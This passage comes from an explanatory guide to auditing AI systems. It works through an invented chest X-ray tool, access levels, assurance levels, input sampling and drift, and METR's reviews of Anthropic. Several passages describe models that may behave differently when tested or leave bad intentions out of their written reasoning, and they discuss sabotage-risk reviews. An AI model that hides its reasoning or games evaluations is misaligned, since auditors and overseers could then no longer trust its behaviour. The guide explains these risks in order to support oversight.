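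Suppose the maker asks to add one more sentence: "The audit excludes images that the tool cannot process." This seems reasonable, since the model could not have made errors on images it never scored.

Suppose the test images include 200 collapsed lungs. The tool cannot process 20 of them, mostly because very ill patients were lying at an angle, and it flags 167 of the other 180. If the auditors exclude the 20 images, they would report a detection rate of 167 out of 180, or 93%, which is above the required 90%. If they count those images as misses, the rate is 167 out of 200, or 83.5%. The rate for at least one type of scanner must then be below 85%, and the committee's chair has to suspend the tool's use on images from that type.

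The excluded images are also a hazard because they go into the ordinary queue, and unless the screen marks them, a radiologist cannot distinguish them from images in which the tool found nothing. The exclusions in the statement's last sentence are less serious because they do not affect whether the tool flags a collapsed lung. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every audit report list its exclusions and give the reason for each, including any refusal of access.

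### Kinds of access

Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only query the system and observe its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's internals, including its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and deployed the model, such as code, data and internal test results. The term "grey-box" usually refers to something between black-box and white-box access, but definitions vary.

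| Access | What auditors can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Test responses as often as they like | How the company trained the model, and abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out |
| Internal documents | Compare public claims with records, test results and earlier drafts | Anything that nobody wrote down or that the company held back |
| Staff interviews | Ask how people made decisions in practice, and check the company's written answers | What the staff do not know or are afraid to say |
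| Model internals | Build stronger attacks, study how the model reaches an answer, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities | How the company uses the model and who can copy it |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should include at least black-box access. Auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly, and the method works on any type of model. The responses give them concrete evidence about that system, which a written description may not. The paper also warns that overly broad access could harm a company's competitive position or help attackers find weaknesses.

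However, it goes too far in assuming that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. They match only if the company gives auditors the same version and settings that its customers use, and if the model does not behave differently when it detects a test. Auditors who can only send queries may be unable to check either condition.

### What query-only testing misses

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with white-box access can attack a model more effectively than auditors with black-box access, who can only query it. White-box auditors can use the model's weights to calculate which changes to an input would most affect the output, instead of searching by trial and error. They can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether its usual refusals hide a dangerous ability. If a black-box test finds nothing, the model may be safe or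 the testers may not have tried hard enough.

Even very thorough querying would probably have missed an issue that came up in a review of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relied partly on reading this text to catch deception. This evidence is weaker if training penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, because the model may have learned to leave them out. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that such training pressure was negligible. When the reviewers asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outsider could hardly have discovered this from the model's reasoning, since a model without bad intentions might write much the same thing as one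 trained to leave them out.

Auditors need still more access to explain why a model misbehaved. After an incident that involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR called for independent investigations of such cases. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and observing how the model's behaviour changes, which would require the developer to retrain the model.

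### Ways to protect secrets

A stolen copy of a frontier model's weights could be worth a great deal to a competitor or a hostile government, so companies limit what auditors can take away. Brundage and colleagues describe several protections from other fields. Auditors can read documents on the company's premises or on monitored computers it lends them. A firm can divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. In mergers, a "clean team" reads the other side's secrets but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

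These methods protect the company but can weaken the audit. Auditors who work on a company's computers may worry that the company can watch their tests and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that also prevent the company from observing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this purpose on specially protected chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

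Redaction hides information from the public but not from the reviewers. METR judges a redaction by the kind of material removed, whether the company's stated reason is accurate, whether the harm from publishing would outweigh the public's interest, and whether the missing text matters to any disagreement between the reviewers and the company. This lets readers who trust the reviewers rely a little more on a redacted report.

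Cryptographers have developed a way to check some claims without showing the auditor anything secret. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a framework for using these proofs in AI audits. For the hypothetical X-ray tool, it could work like this:

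1. The maker publishes a cryptographic commitment to the approved model. It acts as a fingerprint, fixing the weights without revealing them.
2. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a circuit *C*, a long series of additions and multiplications carried out modulo a large prime number. Steps that do not fit this form, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, use a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
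3. The maker proves that it knows secret weights *w* that match the fingerprint and satisfy *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where *x* is the image and *y* is the tool's output.
4. The auditor checks the proof without learning *w*.

The proof would show that the approved version produced this output from this image, but not that the test images represented the hospital's patients or that a radiologist had correctly identified the collapsed lungs in them. Proofs also require a lot of computing. Proving only a random sample of outputs requires less, and gives the auditor a statistical guarantee about the rest. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs suit audits on demand, where confidentiality justifies the extra computing.

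None of these protections helps if a company refuses to show auditors a file. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should treat an unjustified refusal as a reason to doubt the company's claim, as financial auditing standards already provide.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits that reach the same conclusion can differ greatly in how well they support it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. The levels are cumulative, so auditors at each level also get the access granted at lower levels.

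| Level | What auditors see | What they take on trust or may miss | Cost and readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through queries, including its written reasoning, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most company statements. They may miss hidden systems, abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 over weeks or a few months; feasible |
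| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; safety cases; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them | About $1 million or more over several months; feasible by mid-2026 with investment |
| AAL-3, high | The internals of all models; all relevant staff and decisions; continuous monitoring over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year; possibly feasible in early 2027 |
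| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records from the hardware upwards; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Very little, apart from unknown methods of evasion and undiscovered flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year; possibly feasible in late 2027 |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. At AAL-1, auditors look for obvious problems but rely heavily on the company's account. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks can detect sloppy work and selective reporting, but a company determined to deceive the auditors could still succeed. The top level is meant for situations where the parties do not trust each other at all, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

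Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These might be companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best one available. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". They also call for research and pilot audits to make the two highest levels feasible.

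The scheme has weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, so calling it an audit may give readers more confidence than the work deserves. Each level also combines duration, access, breadth and independence into one number. If a team had AAL-3 access to one model and no access to the rest of the company, readers could not learn this from a rating of either AAL-1 or AAL-3. People may mistake the level for a safety grade, although an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company is dangerous.

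The paper's contributors also stand to benefit from demand for audits. Several worked for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, and three were at METR, whose review of Anthropic the paper counts among the first AAL-1 audits. This does not undermine the distinctions in the table, but people outside the auditing business should help decide which level the law requires.

The maker of the hypothetical X-ray tool could get more from a limited audit than a frontier developer could. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors can learn little about a company as a whole from AAL-1 findings unless developing the audited system is almost all the company does. If the tool is the maker's only product, a few weeks' work could cover much of what matters, provided the auditors also visit hospitals.

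### METR's reviews of Anthropic

One example is METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, which has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. From August to October, METR read the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, and sample data from Anthropic's tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability.

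To check Anthropic's answers, the reviewers asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. They had completed only one interview by publication, and it revealed no substantial inconsistency. They could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind the models, and they could not publish its answers to the checklist. They agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic had overstated how reliably its tests would expose a misaligned model. Anthropic changed its report in response to many of their criticisms.

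In 2026 METR examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which 16 employees judged whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% would have had to give the same answer as one who put it at zero.

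Five employees at first gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Private correspondence showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. They still agreed that the risk was very low, because of METR's own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. They did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, so their agreement did not extend to those risks.

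METR had much wider access for a third project, which measured how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. According to NDTV, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

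The private version of Anthropic's August report helps explain the disagreement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version, which stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two or how uncertain Anthropic was.

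Anthropic's control over publication varied between projects. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, under terms agreed before METR staff received employee-level access.

| Review | Anthropic's control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Read the review first, to protect confidential information | Made no changes |
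| METR, May 2026 | Could redact or veto the review | Redacted nothing |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Could redact or veto the review | Redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| METR, November 2026 (both documents) | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so | Redacted most of the key evidence on the speed of research |

A veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers know that harsh wording might prevent publication. Anthropic has since given up the veto for the six METR employees who work in its offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and model design details.

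Redaction can matter as much as a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR.

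His argument is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from everyone outside the project. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and the reviewers disagreed about some of it. A second audit team bound by the same confidentiality terms could read the full evidence and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion.

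## Checking the input criteria

A system can do well in every test and still fail in use if the data it receives differ from the test data. Auditors therefore check the inputs before they measure accuracy. They compare the data the system receives with the maker's written criteria and with the data the maker used to build and test it.

### From intended use to checkable criteria

Statements of intended use are usually too vague to check. The invented X-ray tool is for "frontal chest X-rays of adults, of adequate quality". Two radiologists may disagree about what is adequate, and the phrase does not settle what to do with a file that has no date of birth. A criterion is checkable if two people who apply it to the same image get the same answer. The maker's list might look like this (DICOM is the standard file format for medical images):

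| Kind | Checkable criterion | Hazard if an image breaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patient aged 18 or over on the day of the X-ray; no age in the file counts as a breach | The tool misses a collapsed lung in a child, whose chest looks different |
| Sensor and file type | Frontal view, in DICOM format, from a scanner model on the maker's list | The tool misreads images from a scanner it has never met |
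| Quality | Both lungs wholly inside the image | The top of the lung, where air often collects in an upright patient, is missing |
| Range | At least 2,000 pixels on the shorter side, and brightness within stated limits | A compressed copy loses the thin line that marks the lung's edge |
| Completeness | Patient number, time, view and scanner model all present | The flag goes to the wrong patient |
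| Timing | Image reaches the tool within five minutes | The flag arrives after the patient has got worse |
| Operating conditions | A radiologist is on duty, and staff can see when the tool is offline | Nobody acts on the flag, or staff assume that the tool is still checking |

If the maker has no list of input criteria, the auditors should report that as a finding. The maker, not the auditors, should then write the list, and the auditing committee should approve it before anyone samples the images, so that nobody can adjust a limit after seeing how many images breach it.

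The last row is the easiest to leave incomplete because it concerns the surroundings, not the file. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars to AI in general. Its list of factors can help auditors find gaps, and includes the region where people use the system, how they interact with it, where its data come from, and technical limits such as response time. Region could matter for the X-ray tool if a hospital treats many patients with lungs scarred by tuberculosis.

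Even a precise criterion can fail if two organisations use a word differently. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance for makers of medical devices, gives the example of a field labelled "sex". A hospital may use the field for sex at birth, while the manufacturer expects it to contain what patients report about themselves. Every file would pass a format check, but the system would receive the wrong information about some patients.

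### Tracing each criterion to a hazard

The auditors next compare the criteria with the maker's hazard analysis, checking each against the other. A hazard that no criterion covers may be a gap. For instance, a fold of skin on a bedside image can look like the edge of a collapsed lung. If the maker's analysis mentions skin folds but no criterion deals with them, the auditors should ask what else controls the hazard. Radiologists may recognise the folds easily, in which case the only result is a false alarm.

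Auditors should also question any criterion that does not address a hazard. For example, a rule that rejects files above 20 megabytes might have been written for an old server and now protect nobody, while sending good images back to the ordinary queue.

### Comparing the data with the place of use

The maker should be able to show where its training and test images came from, when hospitals took them, and on which equipment. The auditors compare this information with the same information for the hospitals that use the tool. If 10% of the test images came from bedside scanners but 40% of a hospital's images do, the maker's overall test result is weak evidence of how well the tool works at that hospital.

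Auditors need to word their data requests carefully. AI developers often use "validation" for the stage at which they tune a model, whereas the FDA reserves it for objective evidence that a device meets the requirements for its intended use. An auditor who asks for "the validation data" may therefore receive images that the developers used to tune the model.

The FDA wants test data to be independent of the training data, for example by coming from entirely different hospitals, and it wants developers to have had no access to the test data. Auditors can look for overlap by comparing patient numbers, or by computing a digital fingerprint of each image and searching for matches. They can also check how the data were cleaned. Developers may remove incomplete or incorrect records from the training data, but under the draft guidance they should process test data only in ways that match real use.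 If a maker deleted blurred images from its test set, it would have tested the tool on clearer images than its customers' hospitals produce.

A harder problem arises when a model learns something irrelevant that happens to accompany the disease. The FDA's examples include rulers in photographs of melanoma (a skin cancer) and datasets in which one instrument took all the images of sick patients. If the test data share the flaw, the test will not expose the problem because the model's predictions will look correct.

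The X-ray tool could have this fault. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which shows up on later X-rays. If most of the training images of collapsed lungs were taken after treatment, the model may have learned to find drains. It would then flag patients whom doctors had already treated and miss the untreated ones. The auditors should count how many of the test images with a collapsed lung also show a drain, and ask for separate results on those that don't.

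A study in India shows how much the place of use can matter. Developers in Singapore had built a system to detect diabetic eye disease from hospital photographs, which trained staff took with table-top cameras after dilating the patients' pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports a test of it on 20,489 eyes that field workers had photographed from house to house, with a handheld camera and without dilation. These photographs were also unlike those the system's quality check was developed on, and it accepted about 35% of the ones that were too poor to grade.

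The quality of a medical image can depend as much on the photographer as on the equipment. MDedge reported on an American study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics had a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. Unlike a list of approved cameras, a criterion specifying who takes the image and with what training would capture this difference.

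### Sampling the live logs

Auditors can compare the documented input criteria with logs of what the tool actually received. They should draw a random sample from all images sent to the tool, including those it rejected, because the scored images alone would not show how well the input check works.

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe sampling of this kind for a Google eye-screening tool in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*. Roughly once a quarter, they drew about 400 images at random from all uses of the tool, and three specialists graded each image. Their published results cover 4,537 patients at 45 sites run by the largest partner. But they dropped images on which the graders could not agree, and these were probably among the most difficult. Auditors who do the same should report how many images they dropped and why.

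Suppose the auditors of the hypothetical tool draw 1,500 images from the four hospitals' logs. Two readers look at each image and check the patient's age in the hospital's own records, since the age in the image file may be wrong. They find 45 images (3.0%) that breach the criteria; 18 show children and 27 are not frontal.

Another sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the report needs a range. The Wilson interval, which Brant and colleagues also used, is a common choice because it still gives sensible answers when the count is very small or zero. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* images, its limits are:

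(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.03 and *n* = 1,500, the numerator is 0.0313 ± 0.0087 and the denominator is 1.0026, so the interval runs from about 2.25% to 4.0%.

The tool's input check stopped only 12 of the 45 unsuitable images, or 27%. The other 33, which make up 2.2% of the whole sample, received a score as if they were valid. At that rate, if the four hospitals send the tool 50,000 images a year, about 1,100 unsuitable ones will get through. With only 45 images to test, the check's true success rate could be from 16% to 41%, but even 41% is poor.

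The records show that the check failed because it reads only the labels in the file and does not examine the image. It stopped nine of the 18 children's files, since the other nine gave no age. It stopped only three of the 27 images that were not frontal, because the labels on the rest were blank or said "frontal". The maker could treat a blank label as a breach of the criteria and add a second check that recognises the view from the image.

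The calculation assumes that breaches occur independently, which may be untrue. If 30 of the 45 came from one hospital where a scanner labels every image "frontal", the average of 3.0% would not match the breach rate at any of the four hospitals. The auditors should report each hospital separately and accept the wider intervals.

### No violations in 300 samples

A smaller sample can look more reassuring than it should. Suppose the auditors check 300 random images and find no breaches. If the true share of breaches is *p*, the chance that one random image is valid is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 are valid is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>.

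To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/300, or 1%. This means that if 1% of images breached the criteria, about one in twenty samples of 300 images would contain no breaches.

If auditors check *n* images and find none unsuitable, the true rate of unsuitable images could still be as high as about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 such images, the rate could still be about 1%, which means 500 unsuitable images a year if the system receives 50,000. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the auditors would need to check about 3,000 images and find none unsuitable.

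Auditors can often find rare but dangerous breaches with less work by searching the logs than by enlarging the random sample. For example, they could pull every file with a blank age field. They should exclude these files from the overall breach rate, since they did not select them at random.

### Feeding in faulty inputs

Logs contain only faults that have already happened, so the auditors deliberately send the system faulty images to learn how it handles others. They should use a separate copy of the system with fictitious patients, because a false flag on the live reading list could delay the response to a real one.

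The maker should state the right response to each fault before the test. The system might reject the image, score it with a warning, or carry on as normal. An invented set of results follows:

| Image sent | Right response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Child, correct age in the file | Reject | Rejected, with a note on the screen |
| Child, age left blank | Reject | Scored as an adult |
| Side view, labelled "frontal" | Reject | Scored |
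| Top of one lung cut off | Warn | Scored without a warning |
| Patient turned slightly to one side | Carry on | Scored |
| Image delayed by three hours | Warn | Scored without a warning |
| Completely black image | Reject | Not scored, but the screen showed "nothing found" |

The black image exposed the worst fault. The software detected that it could not analyse the picture, but staff would read its message as reassurance.

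Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues argue that a system should recognise inputs unlike its training data and either warn the user or decline to answer. Which is safer depends on what happens next. Declining to answer does not help if the image then sits unnoticed in the ordinary queue. If warnings appear on every fifth image, a radiologist will soon stop reading them.

A frontier model accepts almost any text, so its developer cannot list all the valid inputs. But its safeguards were tested under particular conditions. If the developer tested refusals mainly in English and in short conversations, auditors can check the logs for other languages and very long conversations. They can then test whether the model still refuses harmful requests under those conditions.

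### Measuring drift

Inputs can change after testing. The FDA describes data drift as a change in the systems that supply a device's inputs, which may affect its performance without users noticing. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner or start taking more X-rays at the bedside.

One common measure is the population stability index. The auditors divide the images into groups and compare each group's share of the test data, *p*, with its share of the live data, *q*. They then add up the following quantity over all the groups:

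(*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*)

The index is zero if no share has changed. Banks use it to monitor their credit-scoring models, and commonly treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. These cut-offs are conventions and are not based on the risk to patients.

For the invented tool, the calculation might be:

| Source of the image | Test data | Live data | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
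| Fixed scanners | 60% | 59% | 0.0002 |
| Older bedside scanners | 39% | 38% | 0.0003 |
| New make of bedside scanner | 1% | 3% | 0.0220 |

The total is about 0.022, far below 0.1, so the index falls in the "stable" band. Yet the number of images from the new scanner has tripled, from 500 to 1,500 a year at the four hospitals. If the tool works badly on them, three times as many patients are now at risk.

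The choice of groups can hide the change almost completely. If the auditors had put all bedside scanners in one group, its share would have risen only from 40% to 41%, and the index would have been 0.0004. If the test data had contained no images from the new scanner, the formula would have required dividing by zero. Analysts often avoid this by merging the empty group with a larger one, which hides the images that the maker never tested.

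The index can also miss a change within a group. Suppose a software update makes every image from the older bedside scanners darker. These images still make up 38% of the tool's inputs, so the index does not move, even though all of them have changed. Comparing the brightness of images from each scanner would reveal the change.

Drift measures are useful because they can be calculated without knowing which patients really had a collapsed lung. As Vadlamani and colleagues note, that information may arrive late or never once a system is in use. But without it, a drift measure cannot separate harmful changes from harmless ones, so it is best used to decide where to look. The committee could also set a separate rule for small groups, such as a review of the first 50 images from any scanner absent from the test data.

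### Standards in medicine, road vehicles and aviation

Regulators and standards bodies ask for much of this work, but in different ways. For road vehicles, the main document on AI is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024.

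| | FDA draft guidance | ISO/PAS 8800 | EASA concept paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Users, setting and workflow, plus compatible equipment and the way staff should acquire the data | The vehicle's operational design domain, such as its roads, weather and traffic | Conditions for the machine-learning part, traced to those for the whole system |
| Data for building and testing | Sources, sites, dates and limitations; test data that are independent and represent the intended patients | Requirements for each dataset, derived from the safety requirements, and upkeep of the dataset over its life | Written requirements for origin, accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence |
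| Unsuitable live inputs | Known limitations, instructions for preparing inputs, and the effect of losing an input | Safety measures in the design and during operation | Monitoring of both the range and the distribution of inputs, with deviations shown to users |
| Status | Non-binding draft | Voluntary specification | Guidance for companies seeking approval |

EASA's paper goes furthest on live inputs. Monitoring the distribution means that a system should detect unusual combinations of inputs, even when each input is acceptable alone. The FDA's draft is more specific about people and paperwork, perhaps because hospitals differ in who takes an image and how. It also recommends separate results for different patient groups, sites and types of equipment, which would help an auditor find small groups that a drift index can miss.

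The road-vehicle specification deals with a problem that the X-ray tool does not have. A medical tool can leave an unsuitable image to a radiologist, but a driverless car that meets fog has to slow down or stop somewhere safe, and stopping on a fast road is also dangerous. The car's response to unsuitable inputs therefore needs its own hazard analysis.

None of these documents gives a general limit on how many unsuitable inputs are acceptable. An auditor therefore cannot fail the X-ray tool just because 2.2% of its images wrongly get through, but has to compare that figure with a limit the maker or the committee set in advance. The FDA's document was still labelled a draft in July 2026, and an FDA agenda lists the final version as a lower priority. EASA began consulting on more detailed rules in November 2025.

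### Google's eye-screening tool in Thailand

A well-documented case from Thailand shows what can happen when a system rejects too many inputs, rather than accepting too many, as in the faults described so far.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's tool could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

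The tool had already done well on Thai data. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested it on 25,326 images from the national screening programme. But all of these images were gradable, so the test could not show how often the tool would reject an image in a clinic.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics to find out how they used the system. Emma Beede, a researcher at Google, wrote in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the team visited regularly over eight months, alongside a separate study of the system's performance.

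The tool rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a certain quality, to protect its accuracy. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures came out blurred or with dark areas. The tool processed images on remote servers, so slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

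Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That could mean lost wages, a long journey, and worry about a disease they might not have. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some spent time retaking or editing it. Editing should concern an auditor because an edited image may pass the quality check without containing any more information about the eye.

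The team then changed the study's rules so that eye specialists would review ungradable images alongside the patient's records and decide whether a visit was necessary. This dealt with the harm from a rejection without requiring the tool to grade images it could not read reliably.

It is unclear how many of the rejections were unnecessary. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* covers earlier photographs from the Thai programme, taken with at least seven camera models. Specialists judged 20.9% of the 19,408 images ungradable, close to the tool's rejection rate in the clinics. Poor photographs may therefore explain more of the problem than an overly strict tool does. The comparison is rough, though, because the two sets of images came from different clinics and years.

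### What happened afterwards

The tool stayed in use and spread. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports a trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The tool performed about as well as retinal specialists, who checked every image as a precaution. In the trial, 31.5% of patients were referred, but this figure combines those with signs of disease, those with poor eyesight and those whose images the tool could not grade. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician puts the share of images rejected in the trial at 8% to 39%. An average across the sites would have hidden how poorly the check suited some conditions.

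The results from India allow a more direct test of the tool's strictness, because specialists judged the same images. Brant and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google, found that the tool called 20.9% of images ungradable, while the specialists rejected only 13.1%. The tool also rejected more images from patients over 60 (32.5%) than from younger ones (14.9%). Cloudy lenses and pupils that do not open fully may explain the difference, although the researchers had no photographs of the front of the eye to confirm this.

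The designers reportedly chose a strict setting to give the diagnostic model better images, and an institution could in principle change it. A strict setting also raises the accuracy figures because they cover only the accepted images. The exclusion that the X-ray tool's maker proposed has the same effect.

Google has since licensed the model to partners in India and Thailand. According to *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026), the model had been used for more than a million screenings in those countries and Australia by March 2026.

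For the invented X-ray tool, the auditors should therefore report both the share of images rejected and the share wrongly accepted, broken down by age, hospital and scanner. They should also track how long a sample of the rejected images waited for a radiologist, because a strict check may reject images from the very ill patients who most need a fast reading. The committee could accept a strict check at a hospital where a radiologist reads every rejected image within half an hour, but refuse it where those images wait until morning.

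## Checking the technical requirements

A system can receive valid data and still perform badly. The audit team therefore tests the system against its technical requirements and checks whether those requirements cover the ways it could hurt someone.

### From hazard to test result

Nobody can test a requirement that the invented X-ray tool flag collapsed lungs "quickly". The tool's maker would have to specify a time limit, the images it applies to, and how often the tool may exceed it. For example, during the busiest hour of the day, 99% of valid images must get a score within three minutes of reaching the server, and none may take longer than ten.

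In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues propose rewriting laws and guidelines as audit rules with only two outcomes, compliant and non-compliant. This leaves the auditee less room to negotiate. But a system that narrowly misses a limit then receives the same result as one that misses it badly, so auditors should also report the measured figure.

Each requirement should trace back to a hazard and forward to a test and a dated result, a practice called requirements tracing. Part of the record for the invented tool might look like this:

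| Property | Hazard | Requirement | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A patient with a collapsed lung waits in the ordinary queue | Flag at least 90% of collapsed lungs on each type of scanner, and at most 5% of other images | Run the tool on images that two radiologists have read | 93% overall, but 77.5% on bedside scanners |
| Robustness | A hospital's software compresses images and blurs the lung's edge | Compression removes at most 1% of flags | Send the same images twice, original and compressed | 19 of 372 flags (5.1%) disappeared |
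| Response time | The flag arrives after the patient has got worse | 99% of scores within three minutes, all within ten | Time every image in the busiest hour for 30 days | 99.2% within three minutes; the slowest took 47 |
| Human override | Staff cannot move up a patient whom the tool ranked low | A radiologist can move any image to the top within ten seconds | Watch ten radiologists try | Nine succeeded; one could not find the button |
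| Logging | Nobody can reconstruct a missed case | Record the version, threshold, score and time for every image | Reconstruct 20 past cases from the logs alone | Three cases lacked the version |
| Security | An intruder changes the threshold | Only two named people can change it | Outside testers try to break in | A former employee's account still worked |
| Safe failure | The server stops, and staff assume that it is still checking | A warning appears within one minute | Disconnect a test server | The warning appeared after 40 seconds |

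Auditors can trace the chain from hazards to requirements to test results in both directions. If they start with a few hazards and work forward to the raw test data, they may find a hazard that nobody tested. If they start with a few results and work back, they may find that a test used an old version of the system, or that someone loosened the requirement after seeing the result.

An average response time would be misleading, because in this test it could be under a minute even though one image took 47 minutes. In the test, 0.8% of images missed the three-minute limit, which would come to 400 a year at hospitals that send 50,000. The auditors should find out whether most of the late images arrived at the same hour, perhaps while the server was making backups.

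A working override button does little good if staff trust the tool too much to press it. To test for this, the auditors could add images of collapsed lungs that the tool had missed to a simulated reading list and count how many radiologists open them early.

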